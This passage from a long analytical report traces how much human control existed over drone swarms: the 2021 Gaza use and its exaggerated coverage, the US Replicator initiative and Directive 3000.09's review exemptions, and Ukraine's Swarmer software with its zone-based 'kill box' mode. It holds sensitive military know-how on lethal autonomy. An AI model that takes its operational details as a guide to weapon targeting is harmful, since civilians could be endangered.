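| Searching | Each drone watches a patch of ground | Drones, with Torch 750 comparing intelligence | Drones collect intelligence | Swarm |
| Accepting the target | No description | Assessment at the company command post | No description | No description |
| Attacking | Other aircraft or ground units | "Drone swarms", possibly with supporting units | Other drones | Swarm |
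| Approval of each target? | Implied | Implied more strongly | Open | Open |

Software may have helped assign the weapons even if a person approved every target. Torch 750 can assign one unit to attack a target that another has found. StrategyPage reports that an Israeli fire control system works out which weapons are available and ranks the targets, and that targets found by the swarm received priority. If so, an officer may have been approving a pairing of target and weapon that the software had proposed.

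In July 2021, drone swarm researcher Zachary Kallenborn reviewed the reports in Defense One's *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone*. He concluded that a small number of drones had coordinated their searches and sent information to an app, while mortars and ground-based missiles carried out the strikes. He found "no indication" that the swarm had decided whom to kill and called it human-controlled, so he thought a treaty banning autonomous weapons would probably not cover it. His reading fits the more detailed accounts, but it relies on the same few reports and adds no new witness testimony.

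### How the drones became "fully autonomous"

The exaggeration began in the original reporting. Eshel introduced the company's equipment as "autonomous drones" that operate in groups and "deliver precision attacks". Gross wrote in his first paragraph that the army used flocks of drones to spot rocket launches "and attack those sites", and explained only later in the article that other units had done the attacking.

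International Business Times went further, saying in a summary at the top of its article that drone swarms "do not require human input". This general claim about the technology is doubtful, since the operators of Perdix and OFFSET gave their swarms orders throughout. Above a story about Gaza, it also reads as a description of what happened there. The article ends by referring to "the autonomous drone swarms that attacked Hamas targets", even though it notes in the same passage that the army had released no specifics about them.

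Some writers also merged the drones with a separate use of AI. The army had used software to help human analysts search satellite and aerial images for launchpads, and Gross connects military intelligence's slogan of the "first AI war" with that work. IFLScience's *First AI War* says in one sentence that the army used "a swarm of AI-guided drones and supercomputing" to comb through data and find targets. Fox News reported that the army had employed AI to "identify and strike" targets. These accounts make it appear that the image-searching computers chose the targets and the drones attacked them, with no role for the analysts.

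Writers working from New Scientist's report disagreed about whether a person was involved. According to ForkLog's *Israel deploys the world's first AI-guided drone swarm in real combat*, the AI linked the drones into one network, but a human issued the commands and directed the group. ForkLog also reports that the Israeli military itself claimed a world first, while International Business Times attributes the claim to no one and adds "probably". A UN report about a drone in Libya had recently prompted headlines about machines that attack people without an order, which encouraged dramatic readings of the Gaza story. ForkLog ended its article with the Libya case.

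Legal Insurrection's blog post *Israel Deployed Artificial Intel-Driven Drone Swarms to Spot Terrorist Targets* begins by saying that drone swarms located and eliminated targets. It then quotes the paragraph from Gross's fuller account in which other aircraft and ground units made the attacks. In the comments, one reader asked what the AI was for if the drones only watched for launches and reported them. Another suggested that software was recognizing smoke and heat, but called this pure speculation.

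The strongest claim of autonomy appears in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time*, is labeled "AI generated". According to it, the drones were "fully autonomous", operated "without human intervention after mission launch", identified and attacked targets, and killed numerous militants. By this account, humans approved only the launch. Neither Eshel nor Gross reports anything like this, and neither gives a death toll.

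Based on these claims, the monitor classifies the event as an incident rather than a hazard because, according to the entry, the AI system directly caused injury and death. A notice on the page states that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. A researcher counting incidents in the database could easily miss that notice and record Gaza as a confirmed case of drones killing without human control.

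Retelling could also make the human role sound more certain than it was. StrategyPage describes one operator telling a swarm of several dozen quadcopters where to go, where to look and for how long. In that account, the software would have a modest role and other weapons would do the firing. But the early accounts don't mention a single operator controlling the swarm, and Gross writes of "small flocks". StrategyPage also acknowledges that Israel had provided few details about the control software.

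The Jerusalem Post reported more cautiously that Israel had revealed little about the technology or how soldiers had used it. It rejected the label "killer robots" and instead described unmanned systems working together. It added that Israel had total control of the airspace and apparently met little electronic warfare. Those conditions made human control easier, because a military company with working radio links can send pictures to a command post and wait for an answer. Heavy jamming may make that impossible.

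### Doubts about the "first swarm"

Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, told Gross that it wasn't clear whether these were the first drone swarm attacks anywhere. An army could have used a swarm earlier without disclosing it. Inbar made the narrower claim that Israel had seldom if ever officially acknowledged such a use before, but he still considered the operation a significant milestone.

Whether the drones formed a swarm depends on what they communicated to each other. Inbar's broad technical definition covers any number of aircraft flying together for a specific mission, including a light show. Gross adds that the aircraft must communicate and coordinate to some extent. At the simplest level of coordination Inbar described, a person controls one drone and four others copy it. In a larger swarm, a more capable drone might send five aircraft to one street and five to another, and the operators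 would not necessarily know in real time.

No published account of May 2021 establishes which level applied. According to Gross's subheading, the drones communicated with each other, and Defense Update says that they shared a network and worked as a group. Neither describes a drone taking over the patch of another that was low on battery, or the group rearranging itself after losing a drone. The drones would count as a swarm under the definition used here if they divided the ground among themselves. But planners could have assigned the patches on a map before takeoff, and drones that merely stayed over them would not count.

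Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point later in 2021, Kallenborn acknowledged that "not much is known about the event", yet still called it a true drone swarm whose members made collective decisions. *Swarming Drones*, a later handbook chapter by Kallenborn, states without qualification in its abstract that Israel had become the first state to use a swarm in combat. The public evidence for the drones being networked is stronger than the evidence that they made decisions collectively.

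Arthur Holland of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research was more guarded. He told New Scientist, in remarks that International Business Times reprinted, that the systems probably fell "quite far short" of the large, intelligent swarms that could one day disrupt warfare. He thought that, if confirmed, they would be a small step toward more autonomy and cooperation between machines. Two specialists in distributed systems used a much stricter definition in War on the Rocks, which excluded drones that follow a leader and a hundred drones under one operator. After interviewing at least a hundred experts, they had seen "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere".

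These disagreements have little bearing on who approved the attacks. But much of the coverage treated "true swarm" and "autonomous killing" as the same claim, so evidence of a true swarm seemed to support the claim of autonomous killing.

### Israeli drone operations since 2021

The army liked the results, and its ground command recommended converting all combat support companies in the regular forces to the seek-and-destroy model over the following year, according to Defense Update. Mem described Gaza as something of a trial run for a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon and told Walla that his soldiers were already preparing for operations in the north.

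Small drones became common in the wars that followed in both places. *A Case Study on Integrating Tactical Drones*, by Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed for the Modern War Institute, describes the change most fully. One reserve paratrooper brigade bought more than a hundred commercial drones. Soldiers used drones to search buildings and tunnels, direct fire, attack, and sometimes communicate with people who wanted to surrender. Chávez and Swed credit the Ghost Unit with a method in which a ground force uses its own drones as it moves from identification to targeting, authorization and "elimination". They write that this method spread quickly to the rest of the army during the Gaza campaign.

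Authorization is a separate step in that sequence, which suggests that a person still had to agree to an attack. Chávez and Swed don't say who gave the authorization, what that person saw or whether it covered one target or several. They mention "packs" and "drone bands" of reconnaissance and attack drones but don't describe the drones dividing tasks among themselves. Swed served in Israeli special forces and as a reserve captain, so he knows how such units work and may also have some sympathy for the army's view that drones help spare civilians.

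The closest thing to a swarm in Chávez and Swed's study is a formation of quadcopters used in a live-fire exercise in 2022. The quadcopters hovered over buildings and imitated mobile phone towers, so that phones inside would connect and download software. Soldiers could then check whether the phones belonged to known combatants. Chávez and Swed were unsure whether the system was in operational use. A person who approved an attack on that basis would know that a particular phone was in the building, but might not know who was holding it or who else was there.

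Other reports give results without explaining how much control humans had. Ynetnews' *Israel's elite drone unit emerges as lethal force* credits the army's Sky Rider drone unit with killing more than 700 Hamas and Hezbollah fighters in Gaza and Lebanon. Readers cannot tell from that number how many drones one soldier directed or whether the aircraft coordinated. Independent checking has also been difficult. As of November 2024, Israel had not allowed outside journalists independent access to Gaza, according to Michigan Public, whose report on rifle-firing drones relied on witnesses and manufacturers' videos. The Israeli military declined to comment for a 2025 Wall Street Journal report on drone swarms.

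The transfer of decisions to lower-ranking officers is the part of the 2021 experiment that has clearly lasted. Israel Hayom's *IDF's answer to Hezbollah* (2026) describes an army development lab that builds explosive drones for infantry. A company commander used to request an attack helicopter, a larger drone or artillery, but can now attack from the air with his own drone. Those requests took time, but they also meant that someone outside the company considered the target and could refuse.

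## The Replicator initiative, 2023–2025

On August 28, 2023, Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative, a plan for the American military to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years. The Israeli company in Gaza had flown small groups of drones, but Hicks wanted enough aircraft, boats and other vehicles to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. She also promised that a human would always be responsible for the use of force. Two years later the military had received hundreds of machines, according to the best public evidence, and still lacked software that could command many different kinds together.

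### The goal

Hicks explained the plan in a second speech on September 6. The military would field "multiple thousands" of "attritable" autonomous systems, meaning machines cheap enough to lose, across air, sea, land and space within 18 to 24 months. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) reports that she ruled out a new program office and new money for the coming budget year. Her examples included solar-powered sensor pods at sea, ground vehicles that carry supplies and flocks of aircraft on "a range of missions".

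The fullest account of what happened next is *Move Fast and Scale*, a history that Hicks published in June 2026 with her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman. The armed services nominated projects that were already under way. Hicks chose among them and oversaw the initiative with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, coordinated the work. The first phase cost about $1 billion over two years. Hicks and Sherman decided early on to keep some details permanently secret so that China's military wouldn't learn them.

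Hicks told reporters in November 2023 that the test of Replicator was whether the department fielded thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, according to a transcript from the Defense Writers Group (2023). The department could pass that test even if none of the systems communicated with each other.

At the same meeting, a reporter who had spoken with a company that builds autonomous boats said it could have 500 boats fall into formation the next day but was "a long way away" from the complex cooperation everyone wanted. Hicks replied that the problem was largely software and called the vehicle itself mostly "a bus" for the technology on board. Boats that only hold a formation are not a swarm, so meeting the numerical goal alone would not have produced one.

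### A human responsible for the use of force

In her September speech, Hicks said the Pentagon already knew how to put autonomy into weapons responsibly. "There is always a human responsible for the use of force, full stop," she said, according to The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense* (2023). She presented this as existing policy and announced no extra restriction for Replicator.

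A person can be responsible for an attack without having chosen its target. Hicks's promise would therefore hold whether a person approved each target, a zone or only the launch, although a listener could easily take it to mean that a person approves each target.

Other officials were no more exact. Craig Martell, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in early 2024 that the department would not let new technology usurp the military's judgment (The Washington Times, 2024).

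T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed the first phase until mid-2025, described the human role in more detail. In the transcript of the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he predicted that cheap chips would soon steer small attack drones to a tank's weak points, such as its tracks. Commanders would still exercise "appropriate human judgment", he said, and the decision to send a weapon to kill a tank would matter more as machines took over the killing. He thought AI performs too poorly in unfamiliar situations to replace that judgment.

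Allen therefore expected a human to make the decision before the drone's final approach, but it is unclear from his remark whether a soldier would pick out one tank on a screen or send the drone to look for tanks.

Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, interpreted the announcement as a plan to deploy vast numbers of autonomous weapons. Hicks had said that attritable autonomous systems and weapons "are not synonymous". Some such systems, such as supply vehicles, are unarmed, but her statement didn't specify what the armed ones would do. In March 2024 Public Citizen (2024) and thirteen other groups asked her and the defense secretary to state that Replicator would not employ autonomous weapons. They argued that such weapons are unethical even if a human is "ultimately" responsible, and that swarms add risk because nobody can fully predict how autonomous systems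 will behave in a network.

### Which weapons need a senior review

The policy behind Hicks's promise was Directive 3000.09, which she had signed in January 2023. Besides its general standard of human judgment, the directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

Three officials must agree at the first stage: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. At the second stage, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials consider whether commanders can exercise judgment over the weapon and whether it will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits has to stop the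 attack or ask its operator for further instructions.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which they work as autonomous ones;
- autonomous weapons under an operator's supervision that protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects such as incoming missiles;
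- autonomous weapons under an operator's supervision that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing only at objects;
- autonomous weapons that use nonlethal, nonkinetic means, such as jamming, against objects.

The second exemption covers a long-standing practice. The Washington Times cites a 2017 military journal article on Navy ships whose defenses can track and fire on missiles and fast aircraft without an order for each shot, though a person can override the defenses.

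An offensive swarm would fall under the first exemption or none. In the trench example, if the lieutenant's drones can attack only targets she has selected, the Army can field them without the senior review. If an engineer adds a software mode in which the drones choose which soldiers and vehicles to attack inside a set area, the Army needs approval for the weapon, even if the aircraft is unchanged and the lieutenant never turns that mode on.

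The officials conducting the review may permit a weapon that selects targets without a person approving each one, if they think the limits on its use leave enough room for human judgment.

The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, though the weapon still needs a legal review. Hicks was deputy secretary while Replicator was getting under way, and Grady, who oversaw the initiative with her, was one of the officials whose approval the review required. The two people who had promised thousands of machines by a deadline therefore also had power over a safeguard that could delay them, though there is no public evidence that either of them took shortcuts.

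### What the Pentagon disclosed about reviews

In a November 2023 Associated Press article, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported that Replicator would probably force the Pentagon to decide sooner which AI it trusted enough to deploy, including on weapons. Scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials hardly disputed that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years.

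Officials said publicly that humans would stay in control. Experts expected faster computers and direct communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, particularly in swarms. This seems reasonable, because one person cannot judge a hundred targets in a few minutes. But Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy pilot, said at the time that the Pentagon's AI mostly helped people make sense of information and that none of it was "running around on its own".

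Bajak also asked whether the Pentagon was formally reviewing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, but a spokeswoman would not say. The question covered the whole department, so a yes would not have shown that the weapon was part of Replicator.

Hicks and Sherman describe many of the obstacles Replicator's managers had to overcome, from budget rules to the cybersecurity of small suppliers, but they don't mention a review under the directive. They credit Michael Horowitz with an influential early judgment that the goal was technically feasible. Horowitz also spoke for the department on autonomy policy, as in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), so at least one person who knew the rules well was involved from the beginning.

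The department may have been silent about the review because none was required. That would be the case if every armed system in Replicator could attack only targets that an operator had selected. The department may also have held a review and classified it, or Hicks may have signed a waiver. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

### The systems and who picks their targets

Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023. The Pentagon waited until May 2024 to announce it and named only one of its systems, the Switchblade 600. The first deliveries followed within weeks. Hicks approved a second group that summer, and the Pentagon announced parts of it in November 2024.

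The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition from the American company AeroVironment. In ordinary use, a soldier watches video from its camera, picks a target on a tablet and orders the attack, and can still call it off during the approach. The soldier approves each target, and software steers the last stretch. A weapon that works only in this way would not need the senior review.

Replicator bought the Marine Corps the Altius-600, a tube-launched drone that can carry a warhead, from the defense company Anduril. The public evidence on who selects its targets is weaker. Anduril promotes software that lets one operator direct several of its aircraft at once, so the operator may not watch each one as closely as a Switchblade operator watches a single drone. One operator could still approve every target, but the number of drones alone doesn't show whether that happens.

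The other known aircraft raise the question less directly. At the Brookings Institution, Allen described Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100 as reconnaissance drones for the Army. A person might use their pictures to choose a target for a separate weapon. The Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, which Replicator helped accelerate, was meant to make long-range strikes cheaper and was still in development. Allen expected the Navy's uncrewed boats to be the most important result, but said little about how they would fight.

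Allen also described an Army brigade that had owned almost no modern drones before Replicator. After exercises with the Switchblades and reconnaissance drones, its commander counted them among his most lethal weapons. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing what the Pentagon still had to fix. Allen had reason to tell a success story, so his mention of these faults makes his account more believable.

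### ORIENT and ACT

To work as a swarm, drones bought from several companies must exchange information even when an enemy jams their radios, and software must divide the work among them even though they were not designed to cooperate. In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit announced contractors for two projects to solve these problems.

ORIENT (Opportunistic, Resilient and Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology) was meant to keep commanders connected to their drones when links failed. Its contractors were Viasat, Aalyria, Higher Ground and IoT/AI. Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero were the contractors for ACT (Autonomous Collaborative Teaming), whose software would coordinate hundreds or thousands of uncrewed vehicles of different types.

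ORIENT and ACT affect human control in different ways. A commander who approves each target needs a link that can send her images and carry back her orders, and a network like ORIENT could keep that link open. ACT, which concerns task allocation, could assign boats and aircraft to twelve ships that a commander has marked, or it could find the ships itself within an area of sea she has marked. Engineers could fairly call either version "collaborative teaming", although in the second, software approves the targets.

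Hicks and Sherman say this software is meant to help a varied fleet collaborate in a heavily contested battle. They list command and control among its functions, along with communications. They don't specify when a person would approve an attack, or whether one approval could cover several targets.

That omission matters because of the planned size. At the 20 seconds per target assumed earlier, one operator would need almost three hours to judge 500 targets. To attack that many, the Pentagon would have to assign a large staff, accept a slow attack or let people approve groups of targets and zones rather than each target. "Command and control" could describe any of these arrangements.

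Former officials agree that software was the hardest part. Aditi Kumar, the Defense Innovation Unit's second-in-command until early 2025, told the Brookings Institution audience that the Pentagon's promise of thousands had led her and others to concentrate on hardware at first. She said the real challenge "ended up being on the software side" and that she wished she had thought about it earlier. The military had plenty of data for developing autonomy, but its organizations stored it separately. Allen said the team spent about six months just bringing it together.

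By August 2025 Kumar still did not think the military could operate mixed groups of autonomous machines as it wanted to. "We're not there yet," she said. She thought the task became much harder at around 30 machines. David Berger, a former Marine Corps commandant on the same panel, thought the military could at least imagine how similar aircraft would swarm. He thought it had considered boats and submarines less, and had not yet worked out how machines in the air, on the surface and underwater would operate together. Kumar added that nobody had settled which part of the department would own and maintain the shared software.

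### Numbers and failures

Allen gave the clearest count, saying that when he left, the team had delivered hundreds of drones to military units and put thousands more on contract. Hicks and Sherman date his departure to June 2025, about two months before the deadline. Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, testified to Congress that the initiative had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands". In that statement he claimed progress toward the goal, but not that the military had reached it.

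The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, found that hundreds of systems, not thousands, had materialized by the August target date, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*. The Washington Times (2025) reported much the same but noted that the exact number is classified. These reports may not be independent, since few people know the true figure and Allen had already given his estimate in public. Still, Allen's estimate is good evidence, because he ran the program and had no reason to understate the number.

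Price alone doesn't explain the shortfall. Kumar put the usual cost of a comparable American drone at $150,000 to $200,000, so the Pentagon's whole $1 billion could have bought between 5,000 and about 6,700. Some of the money went to software and more expensive systems, but the Pentagon might still have been able to afford several thousand drones.

The Wall Street Journal found other problems, according to Responsible Statecraft. Some systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build for the Pentagon to buy as many as it needed. Some were unfinished or only concepts when officials selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to obtain software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them.

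In the summer of 2025, two autonomous boats collided in a test off California after a software fault, and the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris was also one of the ACT contractors. The collision doesn't prove that the ACT software failed, but the boats had trouble with a much simpler task than dividing targets in a battle.

### The officials' defense and the critics

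Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on track when they left office on January 20, 2025. They say they cannot tell whether industry delivered enough by August or, if it didn't, why. They mainly criticize Congress, which passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. They argue that Replicator was designed to work within the normal budget process just as that process broke down.

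They also ask readers to judge Replicator by more than the number of drones. Its managers wanted to show the services that the Pentagon could buy new technology quickly, and Congress later put billions of dollars into similar systems. Kumar defended the unfinished systems as deliberate bets and thought some would prove useful after the two years ended.

William Hartung, an analyst at the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of American military spending, called the delays "totally predictable" in an interview with the institute's publication, Responsible Statecraft. He said the Pentagon had never developed weapons on such a schedule. He was more concerned about how it would properly test new technology before buying it in bulk.

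Hegseth's Pentagon was less enthusiastic about Replicator than his testimony suggested. In a statement to The Washington Times, it described the initiative as one of many examples of the department bypassing its own system. By then, the Pentagon had moved the whole portfolio to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command.

The officials make a fair case that Replicator sped up purchases and exposed problems the Pentagon had neglected. But on the available evidence, the critics are right that Hicks missed her goal, which specified a number and a date. Neither side said much about human control, because the officials mostly defended the speed of delivery and most of their critics attacked the program's cost and reliability.

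Secret work could still change this account. In December 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it "in secure spaces". He may have seen drones cooperate in ways the public has not. In the remarks Hicks and Sherman quote, he doesn't describe a swarm or a person approving its attacks.

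If the Pentagon never fielded the software for a mixed swarm, Hicks's promise was never tested in the hardest case, when a commander has armed drones ready, dozens of possible targets at once, and too little time to look at every image. No Replicator commander is publicly known to have faced that situation. A soldier who picks a target for one Switchblade can keep the promise without much difficulty.

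## Swarmer's software in Ukraine, 2024–2026

Some Ukrainian units were bombing trenches with groups of three drones while the Pentagon was still looking for software to coordinate hundreds. The units used software from Swarmer, which Serhii Kupriienko and Alex Fink founded in May 2023. Their attacks are the best-documented case of armed drones dividing an attack among themselves, because a Ukrainian officer has described the procedure and the founders have given many interviews. Both founders say that a person makes the decision to strike. Kupriienko has also described a way of using the software in which a person approves only a zone.

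### How the software works

Kupriienko previously led AI work in Ukraine for Ring, Amazon's smart doorbell company. Swarmer doesn't build drones. According to a profile in The Air Current, it adapts its software to other companies' aircraft and relies on outside suppliers for jam-resistant radios, navigation without satellites and terminal guidance.

Ukrainian soldiers first used the software in combat in the spring of 2024, on large, heavy drones, according to dev.ua's *Swarmer drone swarm*, a digest of Kupriienko's interviews. The company had cut down the first version before giving it to pilots. Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm* describes a program that worked with only one type of drone and had a "big red button" to trigger safeguards and bring the drone home. In July 2024 Kupriienko told Reuters, in a report carried by Kyiv Post, that battlefield use was still experimental.

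Swarmer's system has three parts, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a short article about the company. Soldiers use an interface to plan missions, define targets and authorize force. An AI engine coordinates the drones, and an operating system manages data passing between the drones and their operators. In 2024, reporters called the whole system Styx.

In *#95 Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer*, an episode of The Vertical Space podcast from about June 2025, Kupriienko described what the operator does. The operator marks an area on a map, chooses a type of operation and assigns a group of drones to it. She can close off parts of the map, for example because friendly air defenses there shoot at everything that flies. The software then plans the routes and assigns each drone its tasks. The drones share their positions and what they can still do, and some send video back. The operator may never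 learn which drone carried out a task.

Swarmer deliberately limits its software. In July 2024, Kupriienko said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that a trained model makes the choices, but within strict rules (*Transcript of EP 247*, a rough transcript). He said that, at that stage, it was more important for operators to be able to predict what would happen next than for the drones to be as efficient as possible. He expected to revisit that trade-off in a year or two.

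He also described how two drones decide which of them will attack a tank if jamming cuts them off from each other after a person has ordered the attack. Each drone estimates its own chance of success from its battery, its bombs and its distance from the tank, and it estimates the other's chance from the last data it received. If the first drone calculates 0.75 for itself and 0.95 for the other, it holds back. The other drone makes the same calculation, gets the same result and attacks.

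The method works only if both drones calculate from the same data. Suppose the second drone loses a motor just after the link fails, and its own estimate drops to 0.2. It leaves the attack to the first drone, which is still leaving it to the second, and neither attacks. If the first drone's chances improve instead, both may attack. The person in this example did choose the tank, but she gave the order before the jamming and can't withdraw it if the jamming also cuts her link.

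### The claim of one transmission a minute

According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, which makes it harder for an enemy to interfere. The article gives no source for this. It relies largely on a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report, but that report, as republished by To Vima, does not include the figure. The article also wrongly attributes to a Ukrainian officer a remark that Kupriienko made in the Journal, so its details are not always reliable.

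A limit of one command a minute is unconfirmed but plausible. The officer told the Journal that at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded the network, and engineers could have responded by rationing messages. But the limit is hard to reconcile with other descriptions. Kupriienko told The Vertical Space that an operator can take over a drone and carry out the strike by hand, which nobody could do with one command a minute. The limit may have applied to one version of the software, or only to orders for the whole group.

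If it is true, it would affect the operator's ability to stop an attack more than her ability to approve one. One message is enough to order an attack on a target she has seen on video. But if she changes her mind just after a transmission, she has to wait almost 60 seconds for the next, during which a drone flying at 20 meters a second covers almost 1.2 kilometers.

### The attack on a trench

The officer described a common mission to the Journal, in which a reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs fly to a Russian trench. An operator gives them a zone to search for an enemy position and, in To Vima's words, "the command to engage when it is spotted". The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the two bombers. The drones then decide among themselves which one drops its bombs, and when. In one recent attack, three drones flew to a Russian position in the dark and chose when to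 strike.

The officer's unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. He said that other units had flown up to eight together, and Kupriienko said that the most flown in a test was 25. The company was preparing a test with more than 100 drones. A planner, an operator and a navigator run a mission that would take nine people without the software.

Software therefore assigned the drones and controlled weapon release. It is less clear who accepted the trench as a target, because the sentence about the command to engage can be read in two ways. The operator may approve a zone before the flight, with a standing order to attack an enemy position once the drones find one. Or she may send the drones to the zone and approve the target itself, by giving the command once the trench appears on her screen. The sentence is the reporter's paraphrase and doesn't identify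 who or what does the spotting.

Some evidence suggests that a person looked at the target first. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes, again without a source, an operator who orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video and can abort the mission. In an interview included in a dev.ua digest, Kupriienko said that Swarmer did not yet use automatic target recognition. If that was still true in September 2025, a person must have spotted the trench. But the digest draws on interviews from different dates, and one was more than a year old by then.

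The Journal's wording fits a standing order at least as well, since the operator seems to hand over the zone and the command together. Kupriienko's summary, "You set the target and the drones do the rest," fits either reading, because a soldier can set a target by pointing at a picture or typing a description. Someone probably saw the trench on video before the drones attacked it. The main reason to think so is Kupriienko's low opinion of battlefield computer vision at the time, though the officer's account alone doesn't prove it.

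The difference may be small if the planner already knows where the trench is. A trench doesn't move, so a small zone around it is nearly the same target as the trench itself. But people can enter or leave the trench after the approval, which covers everyone who is there when the bombs fall.

One approval may also cover many bombs. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, each bomber can carry as many as 25 small ones, and the drones keep attacking until they recognize that the target is destroyed. With two bombers, a single command could release 50 bombs over several minutes. If the survivors put up their hands after the third, only a person who is still watching, and can still reach the drones, could spare them. (The Journal mentions neither the number of bombs nor the rule for stopping.)

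The officer's account is better evidence than most of what exists about swarms in combat, because he used the software himself, gave numbers and volunteered a fault. But the Journal did not name him or his unit, or give the place and date of the attack, and no second soldier has publicly confirmed his description. Bob Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the newspaper that such operations fall short of what many people would call a full swarm, with hundreds of drones reacting together. The three drones do meet this report's broader definition.

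### Three ways to attack with the same software

Swarmer's leaders have described three procedures. In the simplest, the software brings several drones to an area, then a pilot takes over and attacks manually. Fink described it to the news agency AFP in May 2026, and The Standard carried the report.

In The Vertical Space, Kupriienko calls the next one "seek and hit". Ten or fifteen drones fly to an area, some with cameras and some with weapons. The operator watches the video and marks a vehicle or a group of infantry, and the software sends a drone with a suitable weapon. A counter shows how many shots remain. The operator approves each target but leaves task allocation and the final approach to the software.

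In the third option, the "kill box", an officer marks an area on the map. Kupriienko's example was a square 500 meters on a side, 35 kilometers away. The officer takes responsibility for there being no civilians or friendly forces inside, and sends five drones with ten bombs or other payloads to find and hit every vehicle that isn't already destroyed. Kupriienko called this "completely autonomous". The Air Current also describes the drones as selecting their own targets within the box.

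| Step | Attack by hand | Seek and hit | Kill box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the area | Person | Person | Person |
| Finding objects | Person, on video | Person, on video | Software |
| Accepting the target | Person | Person | Software |
| Assigning a drone | Person | Software | Software |
| Final approach and weapon release | Person | Software | Software |
| Kind of approval | Each target | Each target | Zone |

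Kupriienko compares the kill box to artillery. In an interview with the Ukrainian outlet NV, quoted in Kryzhanivska's *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026), he imagined ten drones with orders to find and strike tanks or electronic warfare systems in a designated area. He said the person who assigns the task remains responsible for making sure no civilians are there, as with a Grad rocket launcher. He added that the drones don't decide independently what to do, because they work within priorities that people have set.

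The comparison has some force, because a Grad fires unguided rockets across an area, and drones that attack only tanks could do less harm to everyone else there. But rockets land soon after the order, while drones flying at 20 meters a second need about half an hour to cover 35 kilometers, and then they search. A family could drive into the box during that time, making the officer's assurance that it contained no civilians out of date. Drones also rely on software to classify targets, which unguided rockets don't do. A person decides that tanks in the box are legitimate targets, but software determines whether a particular object is a tank, whether it still works and whether it is inside the box.

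Navigation errors make the last of those decisions difficult. Elsewhere in the podcast, Kupriienko said his engineers had to assume that the navigation system would miss its destination by about 300 meters. Each side of a 500-meter square is 250 meters from the center, so a drone that aims for the center and arrives 300 meters off may start its search outside the area that the officer checked. Kupriienko said his team had developed strategies to cope with such errors, but he didn't explain how a drone would know it was outside that area.

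He linked the choice of procedure to distance from the front. At 10 to 15 kilometers, he wanted a person to mark each target, partly because the drones might otherwise attack Ukrainian soldiers. His kill box was farther away, where Ukrainian soldiers are less likely to be. Civilians may still be there, however, so the officer has to check that area most thoroughly, even though it is the hardest to check.

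Kupriienko has also argued that software can make better decisions than soldiers. He told The Jim Rutt Show that troops under mortar fire from a forest may want to destroy the whole forest because they are angry, while AI has no such reaction. The argument is reasonable for choices the software makes inside the box, but soldiers draw the box, and anger can still lead them to draw it around the whole forest.

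No public account clearly shows a Ukrainian unit using the kill box with Swarmer's software. The trench attack comes closest, if the operator gave a standing order. Kupriienko's remarks in mid-2025 suggest that such use was at least not routine. He told The Vertical Space that soldiers badly wanted a drone they could throw into the air and tell to find and strike someone five kilometers ahead, but that nobody had delivered one. He blamed computer vision, which developers had trained on internet pictures of cats. He also mentioned first deployments of autonomous targeting but did not say whose they were.

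A working kill box option would make the swarm an autonomous weapon under the Geneva text's capability test, even if no soldier has used the option.

### The company's statements, 2024–2026

In July 2024 Reuters reported that humans were to step in only "to green-light automated strikes", according to Kyiv Post. That same month Kupriienko told The Jim Rutt Show that the software could cancel an attack or give it to a different drone, but that the engagement should be "always confirmed by humans". The host then asked about fights between drones, which would be over before anyone could confirm anything. Kupriienko answered with a large exception, the kill box. Once a person has declared everything inside it an enemy, he said, the system "can operate on its own".

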